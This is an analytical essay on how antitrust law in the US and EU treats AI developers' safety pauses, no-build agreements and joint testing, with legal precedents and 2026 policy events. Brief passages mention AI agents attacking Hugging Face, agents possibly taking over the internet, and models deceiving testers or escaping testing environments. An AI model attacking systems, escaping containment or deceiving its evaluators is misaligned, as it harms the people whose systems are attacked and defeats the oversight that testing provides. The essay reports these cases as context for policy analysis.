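In 1999 the European Commission used this exemption to approve an agreement by washing machine manufacturers to stop making their least efficient models. Together the manufacturers had more than 90% of European sales. Customers lost the cheapest machines, but the Commission calculated that buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills within nine to 40 months. It also estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost.

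The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors have a chapter on sustainability agreements, which cover environmental and social aims. Benefits to the wider public can count, but only to the extent that they reach the customers harmed by the agreement. Drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe cleaner air, so part of that benefit counts. If European shoppers pay more for clothes made from cotton grown with less water, the benefit to people living near the cotton fields does not count, because they are not buying the clothes.

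The guidelines' examples don't include AI safety, but the same approach would probably apply. Suppose a pause costs European AI customers €10 billion and lowers the chance of a disaster that would cost Europeans €2 trillion by one percentage point. The expected benefit is €20 billion. If the customers are 60% of the people at risk, their share is €12 billion, which is more than the pause costs them. If the pause lowers the chance by only half a point, their share is €6 billion, which is less than it costs them. The race models are too uncertain to show which case is more likely, since removing one of five developers lowers the risk in some models but not in others.

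The Dutch competition authority did a calculation like this in 2013. As part of a national energy agreement, power companies planned to close five coal plants built in the 1980s, with about 10% of the country's generating capacity. The authority estimated that the closures would raise electricity prices by 0.9% on average and cost customers about €75 million a year. It valued the reduction in air pollutants, such as sulphur dioxide, at about €30 million a year.

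The authority gave no value to the fall in carbon dioxide because the European Union caps total power plant emissions through tradable permits, and other companies could have bought the permits that the Dutch plants no longer needed. It therefore concluded that the plan would not qualify for the exemption. The companies could have changed the result by agreeing to cancel the permits. The government later used efficiency rules to force the same five plants to close, and the last two shut in 2017.

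The permits resemble the chips in a no-build agreement. If B stops training and rents its data centres to C, much of the danger moves to C, and an authority that followed the Dutch reasoning would not count that shift as a benefit.

The other European route comes from *Wouters*, a 2002 CJEU judgment about a Dutch bar association rule that stopped lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The rule restricted competition, but the court held that it fell outside Article 101 because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law. In 2006 the court applied the same reasoning to anti-doping rules in swimming. Under this test, a restriction must be inherent in pursuing a legitimate aim and proportionate to it, but the firms don't have to show that customers gain.

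The CJEU sharply limited the use of *Wouters* in December 2023, in three judgments about sport, including one on the proposed European Super League in football. An agreement that restricts competition by object can no longer rely on *Wouters* and needs an exemption instead. The court also described *Wouters* as mainly a doctrine about rules that professional or sporting bodies adopt for ethical reasons. A private contract between two AI companies is very different from such rules, though a standards body's published safety rules would be closer.

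Good intentions don't take an agreement out of the "by object" category either. Ireland's ten main beef processors had too many slaughterhouses for the cattle available, and in 2002 they planned to cut capacity by 25%. The firms that stayed in business would pay the ones that left, which would promise not to compete in Ireland for two years. The CJEU held in 2008 that the plan restricted competition by object, even if the firms only wanted to rescue their industry. The case is the nearest European precedent for a group of developers paying B to stop.

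### When carmakers agreed to hold back cleaner technology

Firms can use an agreement made in the name of public health to avoid spending money on protecting it. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association over their joint work on smog controls. The companies had worked together on these controls since the 1950s and had agreed to share their patents without royalties. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to install any new device before the others did.

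The government alleged in its complaint that in 1961 the carmakers agreed to wait until the 1963 models to fit a device that reduces engine fumes to cars sold outside California, although they could have done so a year earlier. It also alleged that in 1964 they agreed to tell California that exhaust controls were impossible before the 1967 models. California then approved devices made by independent suppliers, and the carmakers found that they could fit their own to the 1966 models.

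The case ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. The companies admitted nothing, but promised to license the patents covered by their agreement without royalties and not to conspire to delay pollution controls. The case never went to trial, so the allegations are weaker evidence than a judgment would be. But California's experience is hard to explain if the technology wasn't ready.

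The European case ended in a finding of infringement. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. A larger tank lets a car clean its exhaust more thoroughly or go further between refills, but it takes up space and costs money. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes and ranges, and each knew that the others would not clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

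In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel only for holding back technical development, so it reduced the fines by 20%. It accepted some of the engineers' cooperation. The companies could lawfully standardise the AdBlue filler neck, for instance, because this did not limit how well any car cleaned its exhaust.

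In 1980, American steel companies recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote at its annual meeting against a proposal to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The companies said they were worried about toxic fumes, but they also sold steel pipes. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

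An AI pause could go wrong in a similar way. Felstead notes that under Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme, a failed test would also stop developers from publishing related research. That could keep dangerous methods from spreading, but it could also delay the discovery of a safeguard or stop outsiders from learning that one developer's precautions were worse than the others'. If developers agreed on how much safety testing was enough, each would lose its commercial reason to do more.

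An agreement on minimum safety standards is much less worrying than one that fixes how much safety work each firm does, because any firm can still exceed a minimum. The carmakers already had a minimum in the legal emission limits, and the Commission punished them for agreeing not to do better. Independent developers matter because, like California's suppliers, they can show that a precaution is possible when the leading companies say it isn't.

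### The defence for a two-firm agreement

For a no-build agreement between A and B, every premise after the first is hard to support. Other developers keep building, so how much the agreement reduces risk depends on who they are and whether they get B's chips and researchers.

Less restrictive measures are also easy to find. A could sell B access on condition that both publish their safety test results, or B could promise not to release a model until an outside laboratory had tested it. These measures would address carelessness directly while leaving a careful developer free to compete. B could fairly object that it would still have to keep up with A, so the pressure to hurry would remain. But that objection supports the agreement only if B's departure would slow A down, and A has not promised to slow down.

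An American court would therefore probably ignore the safety argument and decide the case on whether B's promise supports a real collaboration. In Europe, A and B could present the argument under Article 101(3), but they would have to show that customers get something in return for losing a supplier. The washing machine buyers got lower electricity bills, whereas B's customers would get A's model, which they could already buy.

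The agreement would be easier to justify if its terms were about safety. If A promised to delay its next model until the model passed agreed tests, and B promised not to rent out its chips for frontier training, the agreement would at least be designed to reduce risk. But it would also restrict competition more, because it would hold back A as well as B.

### The defence for a mutual pause

In variant 4, A, B and two other leading developers all promise to stop developing frontier models. The safety argument is most persuasive for this variant, because none of the four can pull ahead while the others pause. But this variant is also the hardest to defend under American law, because a pause restricts output without supporting any joint product. If a judge applied the per se rule, the developers could not present the safety argument.

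The novelty of the agreement and the use of an independent auditor might persuade a judge to apply the rule of reason instead. But the developers would then have to show a benefit to competition, and under *Professional Engineers* safety alone does not count as one. Their better argument would be that a pause protects the market, because customers will not trust AI at all after a disaster. But any industry could argue this about its own risks, as the engineers could have about bridges.

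So variant 4 is probably illegal in the United States under existing law. Felstead points out that even if federal officials decided not to sue, state attorneys general still could, and private plaintiffs could claim three times their losses.

The outcome in Europe is less clear. A court could easily find that a pause restricts competition by object, because it limits technical development. The Commission's guidelines allow some flexibility if the developers can show that their main aim is sustainability and this casts reasonable doubt on whether the agreement is harmful by nature. Otherwise they would need the exemption.

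Developers could make a respectable case for a pause. Under the guidelines, an agreement may be indispensable when a firm that acted alone would lose business to rivals that didn't follow, which is the problem a pause tries to solve. An agreement can also cover a whole industry if its members still compete on something important. Developers that stopped training new models could still compete on the price and quality of products that use existing ones. A short pause with a fixed end would be easier to defend than an open-ended one.

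The developers would still have to prove how much danger the pause removed and what customers lost, and a developer outside the agreement might make the pause pointless. If they wrongly concluded that the agreement was justified, each could face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. They would probably fail on present evidence, but they could in principle supply the missing proof. In the United States, the same proof might be irrelevant.

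### Whether catastrophe makes AI different

Developers could reply that the Supreme Court has never faced a danger like this one. Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause triggered by tests, because the harm from frontier AI is catastrophic and diffuse and falls largely on people who are not parties to any transaction.

Antitrust cases have involved harm to outsiders before. People who drive across a bridge didn't choose its engineer, yet the Supreme Court held in *Professional Engineers* that the profession's effect on public safety justified no exception to antitrust law. But an engineer's client wants the bridge to stay up, and engineers had to meet state registration requirements, which usually included four years of practical experience and a written exam. Someone who buys a coding assistant, by contrast, has almost no reason to pay more to keep criminals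 from using the same model against a hospital.

That difference matters because, in the dentists' case, the justices thought insurers had good reason to care about patients, since insurers compete for customers who want adequate treatment. The justices saw no more reason to expect insurers to sacrifice quality than to expect people who hire engineers to do so. If the buyer of a model bears almost none of the harm it might cause, this reasoning doesn't apply, and competition may reward the developer that takes the most risk.

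The possible harm from frontier AI is also larger. After a bridge collapses, courts can make the engineer pay and other engineers can learn from the mistake, which makes the next bridge safer. Neither would help much after a disaster that killed a large part of the population or left nobody in control of the system that caused it. The threat of a lawsuit deters a company too little because it can't pay damages larger than everything it owns.

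These are good reasons for a judge to hear the evidence before condemning a pause, but the judge would still have to decide how to weigh it. The developers would have the best information about the danger, but they would also profit from less competition, and they would be asking for permission to stop competing while still selling models they describe as safe enough to use. Makers of chemicals, weapons or vaccines could make similar claims about rare disasters, and a court has no reliable way to tell a one-in-a-hundred risk from a one-in-ten-thousand risk.

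A trial judge who found the reply convincing would still have to follow the Supreme Court's earlier rulings. The judge could decide that those rulings don't apply because neither the engineers nor the dentists faced a catastrophe, but an appeals court might well disagree. Developers would have to start their pause years before they knew whether it was legal.

The Supreme Court still let the engineers' society ask the trial judge to change the injunction if it wanted a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Developers who want to cooperate under existing law could try a similarly narrow agreement, such as one not to advertise a model as safe before an independent laboratory has tested it.

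## Proposals for exemptions, guidance and government approval

Developers that want to limit competition for the sake of safety could first ask the government for permission. Several leading developers did so in 2026, which set off a dispute involving the White House, the courts and antitrust specialists. The dispute was mostly about mutual pauses and milder joint slowdowns, but two firms seeking approval for a no-build agreement would have to use the same legal tools.

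### From an offer to pause to a request for a waiver

Anthropic had complained about legal uncertainty before. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company's view that "clarity on antitrust regulation" would help settle whether and how developers can work together on safety standards. By June 2026 its Anthropic Institute had published an essay on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds its own successor without human help. In the essay, Anthropic offered to pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The company argued that stopping alone would only change which developer was in front, and it promised to spend the coming months discussing coordination with policymakers, researchers and rivals.

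Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more specific proposal on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. He proposed three steps:

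1. Each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety work.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second were legally difficult and needed government support. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he asked the government to at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

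Such a waiver would protect executives while they talked, but his plan also needs protection for any limit on the rate of progress that they agreed to, because the limit itself would restrict output. Amodei also argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That would appeal to any developer afraid of being overtaken, but a competition lawyer would object to it because customers gain when a slow developer loses business to a faster one.

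Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched the commitment on evaluators the same day, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Two days later he welcomed the idea of a federal safety framework but said that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

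Altman was right if he meant that OpenAI could slow itself down, since a company needs nobody's permission to do that. At the end of September, a day after OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, he told CNBC that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". But if he meant that competitors could agree on limits, section 1 of the Sherman Act applied to them in full.

### Buist v. Anthropic

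Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which would make a subscription worth less than its price. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the subscribers are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

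The plaintiffs rely on executives' statements and press reports, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They say Amodei's essay was the offer, and the same-day replies from Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis were the acceptance. They do not claim that the companies' safety worries are fake, and do not need to, because under *Professional Engineers* a sincere belief that competition is dangerous is no defence.

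This is better evidence of an agreement than California Crane School had against Apple and Google, because the executives are on record supporting a joint slowdown. But it is unclear what they agreed to. Altman firmly committed to letting evaluators in, but praising a rival's essay is not the same as promising to delay a model.

In a similar case in 2015, passengers sued the four largest American airlines, alleging that executives had used public remarks about "capacity discipline" to coordinate how many seats they offered. A federal judge let the case go forward the next year. Those passengers could point to years in which the airlines had held capacity down, but the AI subscribers sued six days after Amodei's essay, before any developer had much time to slow down in response.

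The early filing also makes damages hard to prove, since no subscriber can yet show that a model arrived late. The request for an injunction is stronger, because a plaintiff can get one against harm that is only threatened. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest. Musk supported Amodei in public, but Lehane named only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind when he described several weeks of joint work.

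The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. Altman's statement does help them show that the talks continued. But companies with innocent plans also ask whether those plans are legal. If judges treated such questions as a sign of guilt, companies would stop asking them, and every method of getting approval in advance depends on companies asking.

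No ruling in the case had been found by early December. In *Bryant*, the ChatGPT subscribers' suit against Microsoft in the same court, the judge took about nine months to rule on Microsoft's request to dismiss the case. At that speed, developers could agree to a six-month pause and complete it before a court decided whether to dismiss a lawsuit over it.

Damages could be large even if each customer loses little. If 50 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for a year because their AI improved more slowly, their losses would total $600 million, and triple damages would be $1.8 billion.

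### The government's reply

President Donald Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House on 29 September. Six companies signed the resulting White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and have a board committee read the results.

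Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned to name about ten people to watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The announced steps included no joint limit on the pace of development and no protection from antitrust law. Each company could take the steps alone, so they hardly needed such protection.

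A president's signature would not have protected a joint slowdown in any case. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price argued that federal officials had known about and approved the scheme. The Supreme Court held that informal approval by officials could not give the companies immunity, because the companies had not used the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it.

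Developers asked both Congress and federal regulators for formal immunity, in the form of a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. Law360 reported the administration's response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, using business slang for building an advantage that keeps rivals out. The exemption Law360 describes is much broader than the waiver for conversations that Amodei had requested in September.

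By November Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, undergo tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own development completely, and govern the pace of frontier AI more broadly. Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

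Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed on 30 November that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The suggested measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 5 means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is the same as if there were five equally likely options.

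Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. For example, such training can make a model far better at writing software without making it better at predicting text.

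The legality of OpenAI's proposal would depend on who decides whether the safeguards are adequate. If an independent body applied published tests, and each developer could exceed a limit as soon as it passed them, the scheme would resemble the objective safety standards that courts have often allowed. If rivals decided, they could veto one another's products.

Kaplan's objection also applies to no-build agreements. If B promised not to let its models' perplexity fall below a certain level, instead of agreeing to a compute cap, it could keep the promise and still build a leading coding model with reinforcement learning.

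### Whether antitrust law really stops safety work

Felstead gives the best case for changing the rules. Competitive pressure already tempts developers to cut corners, and a lawyer who sees a small chance of a very expensive lawsuit will advise against cooperating, even if the cooperation would probably be legal. Society then loses the safety work, though no court has found it harmful. Felstead suggests that this caution may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025, since work on unreleased models would attract more scrutiny.

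There is little evidence that fear of antitrust law stops developers from testing together, though it is hard to tell because lawyers' advice is private. Worries about liability could explain the collapse of OpenAI and Anthropic's stress-testing deal just as well as antitrust law could, and three developers worked together for weeks in the summer of 2026 without an exemption. The case for exempting a binding pause is much stronger, because a US court could well rule one illegal.

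Opponents think the companies should not get what they are asking for. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a "ruse" and wants safety talks structured without one until Washington has better leadership. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position benefits if everyone slows down at once, because its rivals have less chance to catch up.

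Much of the evidence supports the opponents of exemptions. Developers can already publish their test results, admit outside evaluators and delay their own models. Exemptions also tend to outlast the reasons for them. Congress largely exempted insurance companies from federal antitrust law in 1945 and did not withdraw the exemption for health insurers until 2021.

The word "ruse" implies that the companies do not believe in the danger, which is harder to support. Amodei publicly asked for a narrow waiver, and firms planning an ordinary cartel rarely announce it. But the opponents don't need to prove bad faith, because even a sincere company can want an exemption that harms its customers.

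In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published anonymous answers from antitrust experts. Hardly any wanted Congress to write a special exemption, but most would welcome guidance from the agencies. Several thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation if the Justice Department answered questions promptly. One preferred guidance because the agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can rewrite a law. Another would skip both and regulate AI developers directly, arguing that the developers had shown their own incentives would not keep the public safe. A single expert was prepared to accept an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, to avoid a slippery slope.

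The published answers are a handful of opinions, not a survey, and the Chamber is a business lobby. Still, antitrust specialists from different political camps had little interest in an exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller similarly argues that developers have more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests.

### Letters from the Justice Department

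A company can ask the Justice Department's Antitrust Division whether it would challenge a planned action. The company describes the plan in writing and provides the relevant documents. The Division then states whether it currently intends to sue, and normally publishes both the request and the answer. The FTC has a similar procedure for advisory opinions.

This works well for joint testing. In 2000 the Division cleared a plan by electricity companies to share information about cyberattacks, which is similar to AI developers telling one another about dangerous behaviour in their models. The companies could share technical information about threats but still had to decide for themselves what to buy and what to charge.

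The Division only considers conduct that has not yet begun, so work that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already started might not qualify for a letter. The Division can also revise its position after issuing a letter. In 2015 it wrote favourably about the patent policy of IEEE, an engineering body that sets technical standards, but in 2020, under new leadership, it sent a supplement warning that people had read too much into the first letter.

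A letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs either. The subscribers in *Buist* could have sued even over a plan that the Division had approved, although a judge might well have taken the approval into account.

Two firms could request a letter about a no-build agreement. In variant 2, A shares its weights and research with B, and B promises not to develop frontier models during the sharing and for a year afterwards. The Division would probably ask what A and B were making together and why the promise had to cover B's own ideas. It might approve a shorter or narrower promise. In variant 1, B accepts a ten-year compute cap in return for ordinary paid access. A and B would be unwise to request a letter in that case, because they would be describing what may well be a naked restraint to the government, which would publish the description.

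### New guidelines on working with competitors

The Justice Department and the FTC published joint guidelines on competitor collaborations in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policies and no longer reflected the law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. In 2026 the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance, and several respondents asked for protection for safety work among AI developers.

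One of the old guidelines' "safety zones" covered research projects if at least three other independent efforts, with the necessary assets and incentives, remained outside the collaboration. If two of the five model developers that signed the White House accord did joint research, three would remain outside, so the project might just qualify. A pause by four of the five would leave only one, short of the required three.

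That zone did not protect agreements that courts condemn under the per se rule, so A and B would first have to show that B's promise was ancillary to their research. Guidelines could help by explaining when such a promise is ancillary. The agencies could say, for instance, that they will not challenge a promise that ends when the supplier's research loses its value, or one that bars only the engineers who saw that research from working on rival projects.

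Felstead would like the agencies to say when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason. A clear statement would reassure companies about lawsuits by the federal government. But the agencies cannot overrule the Supreme Court, and a private plaintiff could still argue that the per se rule applied.

### The law on joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects companies from private and state lawsuits as well as federal ones. Congress passed the first version in 1984 because American companies said that fear of antitrust suits kept them from doing research together. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, including in cases under similar state laws. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. In the earlier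 example with 50 million subscribers, that would reduce the bill from $1.8 billion to $600 million plus interest and costs.

The Act covers experiments, the testing of prototypes, and the exchange and analysis of research information, so a joint programme to test models should qualify. However, Congress excluded several activities from its definition of a joint venture, and four of the exclusions matter here:

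- dividing a market with a competitor;
- restricting what a member produces outside the venture;
- restricting how a member markets or provides its own products;
- restricting a member's other research, unless the restriction is reasonably required to stop someone from misappropriating information that a member contributed or the results of the venture.

Variant 1 fails on every count and has no joint research to protect. In variant 2, A could try to use the exception in the last exclusion, but B's promise also covers engineers who never saw A's material. A promise covering only engineers who had seen it would have a better chance.

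Even a successful argument about that exclusion would protect only the ban on research. A promise not to sell frontier models restricts what B provides to customers, and the exclusions for production and marketing contain no exception for misappropriation. A and B could therefore get protection for their shared work and for some limits on B's research, but the rest of the promise would still fall under the ordinary rules. Conduct covered by an exclusion loses the Act's protection but is not automatically illegal.

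The Act does not protect a mutual pause, because a pause restricts what each developer produces outside any joint venture. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the Act to allow restrictions "demonstrably linked to risk mitigation", under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. The new protection could apply only after a trigger, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability. This would suit a pause that begins when a model fails a test, as in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but not an ordinary no-build agreement, in which B stops on the day it signs, whether or not anyone has found anything dangerous. A and B would have to rewrite the promise so that B could resume once its models met agreed safety standards.

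The Act has also protected standards organisations since 2004, though not the companies that take part in them. An organisation qualifies only if its procedures are open and provide for a balance of interests, due process and appeals. The safety body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to launch would have to include other interested parties to qualify.

### An exemption for sharing information

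Felstead also suggests copying the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share information about cyber threats and defences without violating antitrust law. Developers might already be able to use it when an AI agent attacks somebody's computers. A new version could cover other dangerous behaviour, such as a model deceiving its testers.

This is close to the waiver for safety conversations that Amodei requested. Congress is likely to set limits like those in the 2015 law, which does not permit competitors to divide markets or exchange information about "future competitive planning". OpenAI could tell Anthropic how a model escaped its testing environment, but not that it planned to release its next model in June instead of March. The exemption would not cover a pause or a promise not to build.

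### Agreements that the government sponsors

The Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that Congress wrote for the Korean War, allows rival companies to make voluntary agreements under government supervision. The process has several stages:

1. The president, or an official acting for the president, finds conditions that may pose a direct threat to national defence.
2. Officials meet the companies to draft an agreement, with antitrust enforcers involved.
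3. The sponsoring official certifies that the agreement is necessary.
4. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably do the job, and that doing without an agreement could not either.
5. The government publishes the agreement, which expires after five years unless officials renew it.

Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust suits, unless they acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the procedure to let suppliers of masks, medicines and other medical goods coordinate during the pandemic.

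This tool fits a mutual pause best of the existing ones, because it could stop a case like *Buist*. The definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an official worried about AI attacks on power grids could at least argue that a pause qualifies. But the pandemic agreement was meant to get more supplies to the people who needed them. An agreement to withhold a product would be new, and opponents would challenge whether the law allows it.

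The procedure also requires a willing president. On the day of the accord, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of a technology he expects to matter more than the industrial revolution. His administration also had no interest in a broad exemption. A future president could use the procedure without new legislation, so it is more useful as an emergency plan than as a way to resolve the 2026 dispute.

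A private no-build agreement fits this law poorly. The law doesn't require more than two companies, but officials would have to certify that the country needs B's promise not to build, and the attorney general would have to find that no less restrictive arrangement could provide the same benefit. That is very hard to show if three other developers keep building.

### A law that orders developers to stop

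Felstead thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution. If Congress ordered every developer to stop when its models reached a specified capability, those that stopped would be obeying the law, not conspiring. Amodei's proposed speed limits could work the same way. Companies may also campaign together for such a law, even if it would hurt their competitors, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not cover joint lobbying. The plaintiffs in *Buist* accept that the companies may ask Congress for regulation, or even an exemption.

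A statute would also bind developers that would never sign an agreement, if American law reaches them. This would partly solve the problem of outsiders, which weakens voluntary promises. But Congress would have to define dangerous capability in a way that companies could not easily game, and the disagreement over perplexity shows that developers themselves are far from having such a definition.

In a two-firm deal, if the law already barred everyone from training above some threshold, B's promise would matter only below that threshold, and the law would not protect that part of the promise. A statute that required B to stop while A continued would need a reason for treating them differently, such as B's worse safety record.

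Congress could instead set up an agency to review individual deals. Shipping companies can already file agreements, including agreements about capacity, with the Federal Maritime Commission under the Shipping Act of 1984. The agreements normally take effect after 45 days and are then exempt from most antitrust law, but the commission can ask a court to block one that would unreasonably raise costs or reduce service. A and B could file a no-build agreement with a similar agency for AI and explain what each would do. Felstead, Amodei and the Chamber's contributors do not propose such an agency, or any tool designed for a bargain between two companies.

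| Tool | Joint safety testing | Variant 2, where A shares weights and research with B | Mutual pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department letter | Good fit, but private plaintiffs can still sue | Possible if B's promise is narrow | Possible in theory, with no protection from private or state suits |
| New guidelines | Good fit | Could explain when B's promise is ancillary | Could reassure companies, but cannot change the per se rule |
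| Joint research law | Good fit | Covers the joint work and perhaps some limits on B's research | Excluded unless Congress amends it |
| Information-sharing exemption | Covers the exchange of results | Does not cover B's promise | Does not cover the pause |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Possible, but elaborate | Very unlikely | Best existing fit, if the president wants it |
| Law ordering developers to stop | Could require it | Replaces part of B's promise | Replaces the agreement |

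### Permission in Europe

American approval would not cover Europe, where all the leading developers have customers. In her report on Altman's reply, Constantin says that Europe has nobody to ask for a waiver, which is broadly true. Since 2004 companies have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for an exemption under Article 101(3), and they find out whether they were right only if an authority or a plaintiff objects.

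But the European Commission can send a company informal guidance on a new legal problem, as it did in 2025 for carmakers that wanted to negotiate patent licences together. It can also declare on its own initiative that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement when the public interest requires it, though it has never done so. Either route would suit a pause better than a no-build agreement, because a pause raises a new question about safety, whereas regulators have decades of experience with companies that pay others to stay out of a market.

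### Conditions for approval

The people who propose exemptions or guidance also propose conditions. Felstead wants a restriction to have a specific safety trigger, a time limit and a public review process. Amodei's plan relies on evaluators working inside each company, and he wanted the government to mediate the talks or at least permit them. One of the Chamber's experts suggested a standards organisation could do the work under existing law.

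These conditions would improve a no-build agreement. Publishing the terms would have settled the argument over whether Microsoft had promised to avoid all AGI work or only work based on OpenAI's research. An end date would stop a compute cap from tightening each year as frontier models grow. Outside evaluators could check whether A was using its larger lead for safety work, the main public benefit that A and B could claim.

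Regulators often also require that other companies get the same access. If A had to offer B's terms to any company willing to make the same promise, A could end up with several potential rivals that had agreed not to compete with it. The requirement protects customers only if A must also sell access on reasonable terms to companies that promise nothing.
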